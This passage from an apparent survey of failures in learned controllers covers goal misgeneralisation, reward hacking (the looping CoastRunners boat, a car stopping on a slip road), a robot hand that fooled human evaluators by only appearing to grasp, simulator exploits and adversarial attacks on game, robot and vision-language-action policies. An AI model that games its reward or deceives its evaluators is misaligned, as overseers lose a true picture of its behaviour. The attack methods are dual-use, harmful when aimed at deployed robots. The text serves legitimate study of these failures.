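In the brake-light example, switching the light on by hand would show that it doesn't cause braking, because the driver wouldn't brake. De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. A policy with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, since each input may or may not be a cause. They train one network that can use any of these sets and ignore the other inputs. They then run it with different sets and gradually shift towards those that earn more reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the right set and closed most of the gap after a few dozen runs.

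The team also tried asking the expert about the states where the different sets led to the most disagreement. This didn't work on the Atari games, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. Both versions need each input to stand for one thing, which a pixel doesn't, so for the games another network first had to compress the screen into 30 to 50 numbers. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the results got worse.

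Trying out candidate policies outside a simulator can be dangerous, since one of them may never brake. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a milder intervention: they choose the state in which a run begins. This helps them decide which inputs to hide from the policy, and they prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple simulated control tasks.

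### A coin at the end of the level

A reinforcement learner has no expert to copy, but its reward can be ambiguous too. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels at random. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. On every training level, therefore,

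reward for getting the coin = reward for reaching the right-hand end.

When the coin is always at the end of a level, a policy that runs to the end earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin, so more training on such levels can't distinguish between them. This problem differs from an incorrectly written reward because the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

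Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because many coins lay on its way. The agent's small lead may come from dying or getting stuck less often. In one level, the coin lay in plain view behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

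Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that could not see the coin, and found that their own agent missed the coin less often. The coin may therefore have had some influence on their agent, though far too little to make it turn back.

### What decides between the rules

When the training data fit more than one rule, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

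The researchers expect learners to favour a substitute goal that is easier to recognise than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

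Training on varied data helps only if the variation separates the real goal from its substitute. The CoinRun levels already differed widely in layout and enemies, which taught the agent to handle new levels but not to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level. The agent could then handle coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one in the first four fifths during training.

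No fixed amount of variety is always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The designer also has to notice the coincidence to break it, which is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder with thousands of hours of camera images.

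Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the coincidence automatically. Their algorithm compares the training levels with unlabelled images from levels with moved coins and proposes two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chooses between the rewards by picking one of two pictures that illustrate them, which supplies the one bit of information the original reward left out. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.7% of the moved coins. Training on the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, gave 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary to the company behind the study, so the result needs independent confirmation.

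### Whether "goal" is the right word

One can object that a goal is an observer's interpretation of behaviour. A network that outputs "right" in most situations need not represent a destination. Several goals may also explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues concede that other goals could fit, and tested this one by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time continued through it to the right. Their algorithm also trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come and whose estimates are used to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin,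 which makes it hard to say that the system as a whole had one goal.

One way to define a policy's goal is through its behaviour. This definition compares two explanations of a path. Either an agent produced it while trying to reach something, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed assignment of actions to situations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable but the reward stays low. In a test with example paths on a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the target's former location. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

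This shows that the definition can separate a wrong goal from a loss of skill, at least on a grid small enough to list every possible target. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't settle the question for CoinRun. "Its goal is to move right" is best understood there as a good prediction of what the agent will do in new levels. The distinction matters for safety even if the network represents no goal, because a policy that keeps its skill can get much further toward an outcome nobody wanted than one that causes accidents through incompetence.

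### Visual shortcuts in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models learn largely by imitation, but when they pick up a misleading cue, the result can look like goal misgeneralisation, with the robot competently carrying out a task nobody asked for. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why these models are prone to such shortcuts. One, from a 2025 study by Xing and colleagues, is that robot datasets combine data from different laboratories, with little variety in each. A task may therefore always appear with the same camera angle or background. The other is that the pretrained networks inside VLA models preserve details of a scene that are irrelevant to moving an arm.

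In a test from Xing and colleagues' study, simulated robot arms learn one group of tasks filmed only from the left and another filmed only from the right. The researchers then swap the camera positions and give the usual written instructions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary VLA model never completed the requested task. Its "shortcut degree", which measures how far a model carries out the tasks associated with the camera angle instead of the requested ones, was 0.73 out of 1. The model could still operate the arm, but its actions followed the camera angle rather than the instruction. Two established VLA models, MiniVLA and π₀, showed the same pattern.

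Kim and colleagues changed what the model learns to predict. Their method, called DILL, works in two stages:

1. They take short clips of robot tasks and alter their appearance, for instance the viewpoint, the background or the image quality. One network learns to give similar codes to different versions of the same clip, and so to describe the task. Another learns to give similar codes to different clips with the same alteration, and so to describe the appearance. An additional loss discourages overlap between the two codes.
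2. The VLA model then learns to predict the task code of the next few moments from the current image and the instruction. It also forms a summary of the current image, which training keeps separate from the appearance code. The model computes its actions from the prediction and the summary.

In the test with swapped cameras, DILL completed the requested task 58% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.05. A version that predicted the future in ordinary video features, which mix task and appearance, had a success rate of zero and a shortcut degree of 0.65, so predicting the future was not enough by itself.

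In a real-robot test with the pairings of target colour and viewpoint swapped, the arm followed the instruction in 80% of runs, up from 30%, and the shortcut degree fell from 47% to zero. A version that predicted the present task code instead of the future one did just as well (83% and zero), so separating task from appearance probably accounts for most of the benefit. Predicting the future code improved results in altered scenes by about five percentage points, but the reported margins of error overlap.

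DILL was also more consistent on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the scenes of standard robot tasks. It averaged 69% over four kinds of visual change, against 58% for the best competing model, OpenVLA-OFT. Most of its lead came from new camera positions (68% against 10%) and noisy images (69% against 50%). DILL's training data had included changes of viewpoint and image quality, but this can't fully explain the lead, because an ordinary model with the same architecture and the same altered data averaged only 38%.

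OpenVLA-OFT still did better than DILL with new backgrounds (94% against 70%), with new lighting (77% against 69%) and on the unaltered tasks (95% against 82%). The ordinary model with DILL's architecture and data also scored 82% on the unaltered tasks, so DILL's method doesn't seem to have caused the lower score on those tasks.

The method only deals with the kinds of visual cues that its designers chose to vary. A policy might also rely on where objects usually start, on standard phrases in the instructions or on one demonstrator's habits. Kim and colleagues add that removing appearance everywhere can do harm, because a background that is irrelevant to one task may contain information the robot needs for another.

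## Reward errors and simulator flaws in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner can learn to pursue its training reward and still behave badly, because the reward differs from what the designer wanted or because the simulator differs from the world. In either case, the reward rises during training just as it would for a good policy. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct but the policy learns to pursue something else.

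### A high reward for a bad result

The true objective is what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the number the program computes at each step, and designers usually use it because it is easier to measure than the true objective. A proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks some policies differently from the true objective. Reward hacking means finding a policy that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

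Suppose a designer wants short journeys on a 2,700-metre stretch of motorway with a slip road, and rewards the policy for the average speed of all cars. Nineteen cars are on the motorway, and the policy drives a twentieth on the slip road. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second, while it stands still until the run ends after 600 seconds.

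| Policy | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 27 m/s | 100 s |
| Stop on the slip road | 28.5 m/s | 115.5 s |

Average speed is an imperfect substitute for average journey time, although it seems reasonable because a faster car arrives sooner. One stationary car lowers the average speed by only 1.5 metres per second however long it waits, but every extra second of waiting adds to the average journey time.

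A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Such proxies are very rare. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that if the learner can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a learner can't learn anything from a constant reward. Roughly, this is because both scores are linear in how often the policy brings about each situation, and if two linear functions increase in different directions, some change will raise one and lower the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the learner has only a finite list of policies to choose from. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss would be or whether a real learning algorithm would find such a policy change.

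### The boat and the brick

The best-known example of a reward error comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with those points as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

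Awarding points along the way is an example of reward shaping, which gives the learner feedback before it can complete the task. DeepMind (2020) notes that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Potential-based shaping gives each state x a value Φ(x), such as progress along the course, and adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for a move from x to x′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the boat's losses on one part of a lap of the lagoon cancel its gains on the rest, so a full lap earns no net shaping reward.

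Shaping is hard to avoid in robotics. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers added smaller rewards, so that the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 cm off the table, and 1 for a finished stack. They also tried rewards that rose gradually as the fingers or the brick got closer to the right place.

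Several versions of the reward went wrong. One taught the arm a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. With another, the arm kept holding the brick because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Some made-up numbers show how holding on can earn more. With 100 steps left, holding the brick for a reward of 0.25 per step earns 25. Suppose an attempt at stacking takes 10 steps without reward, then earns 1 per step for the other 90 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Stacking earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, and attempts early in training succeed less often than that.

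In a third failure, the arm flipped the brick over. The program measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a lift.

### More capable learners exploit more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether these problems get better or worse as learners become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured only part of the road network. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten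 thousand times the size of the smallest.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy was optimised harder. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, and the controller's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It occurred in the motorway example, where average speed was the proxy for journey time. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road.

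The precision of the policy's actions mattered as well as its size. In a traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

A proxy reward can correlate positively with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking, as it did in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined. The correlation is measured on the runs of one policy, and it was lower for trained policies than for early ones. Checking the correlation early in training can therefore make a proxy look better than checking it at the end.

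Four of the nine proxies did no harm, and whether some of the others did depends on what one counts as the true objective. The larger insulin policies lowered the patient's medical risk more than the smaller ones did, but they count as worse because they used more insulin and Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the patient's expected costs. The motorway case does not depend on such a choice of objective.

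The team also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They paired each problematic policy with acceptable ones and checked how often a detector gave the problematic policy the higher anomaly score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. One detector did so in 89% of pairs on one traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. Another did so in 88% of pairs on the epidemic task but only 57% on a different traffic task. No detector worked on every task, though these figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

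### Repairing the reward

Designers can watch what the policy does and fix the reward. Popov and colleagues did this, and their final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that they could rely less on shaping by starting practice runs at points along a successful run, which let the arm learn from the reward for a finished stack alone. This method requires a person or an earlier policy that can already do the task.

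Iteration worked there because a flipped brick is easy to see and does no harm in a simulator. It works less well against phase transitions, where behaviour changes abruptly as learners become more capable. A designer who tested the motorway reward on a small neural network would have seen cars merging as intended and had no reason to change the reward, so designers have to repeat the test with each more capable learner.

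Another option is to learn the reward from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network assigned a reward to every step, and training adjusted it to predict the answers by the formula

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

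where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is larger by 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The policy trained on the predicted reward at the same time, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the same trick by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, argued that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour while reviewing only about 0.1% of what the agent does.

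Learning the reward from human comparisons of clips would probably have prevented the boat's failure, since people would mark down a burning boat going in circles. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. But the feedback has to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of it at the start, the learned reward was accurate only for the kind of play people had already judged. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies.

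Continued feedback doesn't help if the behaviour fools the person giving it. OpenAI reports that a robot hand trained by this method to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators approved, and more comparisons of the same video would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This fix was another iteration, and it depended on someone noticing that the approved grasps were not real.

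People also can't judge what a video doesn't show. Standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty from their robot tasks because the forces are invisible on screen. Large forces would still wear out a real robot's gears. In the motorway example, a two-second clip would show that one car had stopped but not how long it had been waiting.

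### Errors in the simulated physics

Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained in a simulator maximises its simulated score, J_sim, which is only a proxy for its real-world score, J_real. Any error in the simulated physics can therefore produce undeserved reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible with little shooting. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

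*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a series of exploits from a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues set up in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at a precise angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' forts. After the researchers fixed one bug, the agents found others.

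Some laboratories replace hand-written physics with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the robot's next state. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined such simulators for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They were accurate on held-out recordings, but none of the 10,000 recorded moments was a fall, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. Outside the learned simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. They had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of a comparison policy.

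Simulator errors can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot models in simulation and found that the simulator often threw correctly placed objects back out. A fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, another physics program, made it register contacts that weren't there. The benchmark recorded these episodes as policy failures.

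### Delay, friction and motor limits

Most gaps between simulation and reality are less spectacular than a ramp going through a wall. Delay is one of the most damaging. Let e(t) be a robot's distance from where it should be, and suppose a policy corrects 1.2 times the error at every step:

without delay: e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2·e(t) = −0.2·e(t)

with one step of delay: e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2·e(t−1)

A policy that corrects errors sharply seems excellent in a simulator without delay, where it shrinks each error to a fifth of its size in one step. On a robot that reacts one step late, the same policy makes the error swing back and forth and grow to about a hundred times its original size after 50 steps. Training without delay favours such sharp corrections because they carry no penalty in the simulator.

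In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) measured these effects on real robots at ETH Zurich. They suspended each robot in the air, moved its legs for about 20 seconds, and replayed the same commands in 4,096 copies of a simulator. An automatic search then adjusted four numbers per joint (inertia, two kinds of friction and an offset in the measured angle) and one delay for the whole robot until the simulated legs moved like the real ones.

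The delay for ANYmal was 7.5 milliseconds, long enough for a joint at top speed to turn almost four degrees. Damping in the joints was about 5 newton-metres for each radian per second. If that rate held up to top speed, overcoming the damping would take nearly half of a joint's maximum torque. A simulator that left it out would then greatly overestimate how fast the robot can swing its legs.

The team then trained three walking policies with the same reward. The one trained without any model of the motors lost control within about three seconds when told to walk forwards at 1 metre per second, and a crane had to catch the robot. That policy could still turn the robot on the spot, so a simpler test might have missed the problem. The policy trained in the fitted simulator walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. So did a policy trained with an older method, in which a neural network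 imitates the motors.

At high speed, the robot still fell short of the fitted simulator. A running policy trained in the simulator reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 on the robot, because the legs needed more current than the battery could deliver and the fitted simulator did not model the battery.

### What randomisation covers

Domain randomisation works well for quantities that engineers know about but can't measure exactly. If the delay might be anywhere between 0 and 15 milliseconds, training across that range stops the policy from relying on instant reactions. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) credits randomisation, together with measurements of the robot, with letting policies walk on real machines without further training on them. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) moved a policy straight from simulation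 to a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

Developers must choose what to vary when they randomise a simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) advises them to "train for the variability you expect". *Physical AI* (2026) points out that simulated physics can be wrong because a parameter has the wrong value or because a whole mechanism is missing. Randomisation helps with wrong values inside the chosen range. But if the simulator has no battery, varying masses, frictions and delays won't reliably teach the policy what happens when the current runs out.

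Widening the ranges also limits performance, since a policy that must cope with every variant can't make full use of the robot it runs on. Bjelonic and colleagues varied the terrain, the ground friction and the pushes during training, but not the robot's own dynamics. They credit this with letting ANYmal walk with straighter knees and use 32% less energy over the same distance, although they compared it with an earlier version of the robot.

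Training on the real machine avoids the need for a simulator. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. It weighs 1.2 kg, runs on power from a wall socket and has 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace. An hour of trial and error would be much harder to arrange for ANYmal, which weighs more than 50 kg. The Open Ant still needs a reward, which its designers compute using an overhead camera that tracks how far the robot moves in the required direction.

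## Small changes to observations that change the action

Nobody intended any of the failures described so far. But someone can also make a controller fail on purpose by altering what it observes. Let x be the observation, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel. An adversarial example for a policy π is an altered observation x + δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

for which the action π(x + δ) is harmful. The perturbation δ contains one number for each number in x, and the budget ε limits how large it can be. For the lane-keeping car, δ might be a faint pattern over the camera image that makes the policy steer hard left on a straight road.

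### Norms and threat models

The bars around δ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, the L1 norm is the sum of the changes (ignoring their signs), and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The norm used to limit an attack determines what the attack looks like. Policies for Atari games often receive the last four screens at 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An L∞ budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.001. Those changes add up to about 28, and an L1 budget of that size would let the attacker turn 28 black pixels white instead.

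A threat model describes what the attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the policy (run it and observe what it does) or train a substitute network and hope that perturbations that work on the substitute also work on the policy. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the training algorithm and the network's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks are realistic because many developers publish their models' parameters.

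### Why tiny changes add up

Take a linear policy with 10,000 inputs:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀,

where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. Each change shifts the output by only 0.0001, but all the shifts go in the same direction, so the total is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If u is a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), the steering goes from straight ahead to full right. With 100 inputs and the same weights, u would shift by 0.01.

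Random changes of the same size do much less because they mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the output typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. With n inputs, an attacker who chooses the signs moves the output about √n times as far as random changes do. An ordinary observation, with values around 1 in size and signs unrelated to those of the weights, produces an output of about 1. The attacker can therefore produce the same effect with changes a hundredth as large as the observation.

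Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. Networks aren't linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. For small changes to a particular image, the gradient then plays the role of the weights. It lists how fast the loss J, a measure of how wrong the output is, rises as each input increases. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

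δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The attack takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reliably fooled many kinds of image classifier, and took this as evidence that the networks are close to linear. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes two rival explanations. One is that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets of the input space, and the other is that networks rely on features that do predict the right answer but that small changes can disrupt.

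### Attacks on game-playing policies

Reinforcement learning doesn't supply a correct action for each observation, so the attacker needs another way to define J. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assumed that a well-trained policy's most probable action is the right one. Their J is log(1 / probability of that action), so raising J makes the action less likely.

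"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested policies trained with three algorithms to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For each game and algorithm, the researchers attacked up to three of the best policies and averaged the scores over ten rollouts.

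In many cases, an L∞ budget of 0.001 at every step cut the score by half or more. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would remove such a change. The perturbation is therefore invisible, but the attacker has to alter the numbers after rounding, just before they enter the network.

For the same ε, L1 attacks did the most damage by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong position, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

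Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't have the target's parameters and computed the perturbation on their own policy for the same game. The attack was weaker if the two policies had started training from different random parameters, and weaker still if they were trained with different algorithms. But it lowered the score significantly in most games, particularly when larger perturbations were allowed. The linear explanation accounts for this transfer, since networks trained for the same task would tend to learn similar weights and so be vulnerable in the same directions.

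### Attacks on cloned policies and VLA models

Policies trained by imitation are vulnerable too. Kalra and colleagues attacked five kinds of cloned policy on three simulated robot-arm tasks by adding the same pattern to every camera image, so they didn't have to compute a new one while the robot was moving. To find the pattern, they summed the gradients over the demonstrations and repeatedly moved the pattern in the direction that raised the training loss. When they had full knowledge of the network, the attack reduced average task success by at least 65%. Patterns computed for one algorithm and used against another reduced success by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on the three tasks, although some policies resisted transfer much better.

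Small changes to observations can also make large models fail. In *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), changes of at most 4/255 per pixel reduced a VLA model's success rate to nearly zero on some groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. These changes are up to four brightness steps, so they can survive storage in an ordinary image.

### Choosing the moment

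An attacker can succeed by altering only some observations. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that targets such moments. It alters an observation only when the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, and it searches for a perturbation that makes the policy choose its least preferred action.

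On five Atari games, attacking only when the policy strongly preferred one action did as much damage as attacking at every step, and it altered only about 25% of the observations on average. The strength of this preference is a rule of thumb for choosing when to attack, because it doesn't measure how much reward depends on the action.

The timing of an attack matters because the damage from a wrong action depends on the state in which it happens. The slow car from the first section hit a barrier after a single wrong command, but the same command might have done no harm on an open road. In a rollout of T steps, the attacker can choose among 2ᵀ combinations of steps to attack. Timing doesn't matter in ordinary image classification, where a wrong label adds one error wherever it comes in the sequence and doesn't change the next image.

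Lin and colleagues also tried to steer policies towards a chosen state. They used a separate network to predict future screens and searched thousands of action sequences for one that would end near the target. They then altered the observation so that the policy took the first action of that sequence, and repeated the search from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to about 40 steps away in more than 70% of trials. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the future is harder to predict. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so the experiment tested whether the attack could control the policy, not whether it could cause a disaster.

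### An adversary for the whole rollout

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put such attacks into a general form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The new version adds an adversary ν, and each step works like this:

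1. The system is in its true state s.
2. The adversary picks an altered state ν(s) from B(s), the set of alterations it may make in that state.
3. The policy acts on the altered state: u = π(ν(s)).
4. The system moves on from the true state s and pays out the reward.

For a car that navigates by GPS, B(s) might contain every position within two metres of the true one. A false reading leaves the car's true position unchanged, but the car steers as if it were somewhere else and may hit a wall.

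The adversary minimises the expected total reward over the whole rollout. If V(s) is the lowest expected total it can force from state s onwards, then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γ·V(s′)],

where the policy acts on ŝ, r is the reward for this step and s′ is the next true state. The term γ·V(s′) makes the adversary take into account where each action leads.

Since the policy no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the altered observations, and its reward is −r. Finding the best attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the adversary can work on by running the policy, without knowing the policy's parameters.

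In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the same group (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that the weakness doesn't require a neural network. They computed a perfect policy for a small grid with a target and several traps, and stored it as a table of actions. An adversary that could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one repeatedly made the agent run into a trap. A policy that also used earlier observations almost eliminated the effect, so part of the problem was that the original policy relied only on the current observation.

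### The worst step and the worst sequence

An attack that does the most damage at each step can do less damage overall than one that plans ahead. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for walking along a corridor for 100 steps, but loses 500 points and ends the run if it falls down a staircase. An adversary that considers only the current step makes the robot stop every time, so the robot earns 0 points instead of 100. An adversary that plans ahead lets the robot earn 10 points while leading it to the staircase, then makes it step over the edge. The robot finishes with −490 points, although the first ten alterations didn't reduce its reward at those steps.

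Choosing the largest change in the action at each step has a similar flaw, because steering errors of the same size can cancel out or add up to a metre, as in the lane-keeping arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues compared these kinds of attack on four simulated robots, allowing each normalised sensor reading to change by 0.05 to 0.15. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added a two-part attack. One part learns which action to push the policy towards, and the other uses the network's gradients to find a perturbation that does so. The table gives the average reward over 50 rollouts.

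| Robot (number of inputs) | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change at each step | Learned adversary, black-box | Learned adversary, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (17) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

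On every robot, the adversaries that learned from whole rollouts did more damage than making the largest change at each step did. The black-box adversary made HalfCheetah and Ant move in the wrong direction, so their rewards were negative, which is worse than if they had stood still.

When the observations are images, the black-box adversary has to choose a value for every pixel, which makes learning much harder. Against a DQN policy for Pong, it lowered the score only from 21 to 20. The attack by Sun and colleagues lowered it to −21, the worst possible score, while changing each pixel by at most 0.0002. Random noise of that size left the score at 21.

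Neither method is guaranteed to find the true worst case in practice. The white-box attack has a proof of optimality, but training only approximates the optimum, and on HalfCheetah the attack did less damage than the black-box one. The damage done by any attack is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Noise and rare failures

Natural noise can be larger than an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't aligned with the network's weights. In the linear policy with 10,000 inputs, random changes of 0.01 typically shift the output by about 0.01, and they practically never shift it by as much as 0.1. Testing an image policy with random noise is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples.

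The difference is smaller for robots with few inputs. Hopper has 11 inputs, so √n is only about 3, and in the table random noise alone reduces its reward by a third. That figure is not very stable, though. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper policy with the same undisturbed reward lost only 8% under random noise. Natural errors can also have a pattern. A badly calibrated sensor may shift every reading the same way for a whole rollout, so its errors don't cancel out over time.

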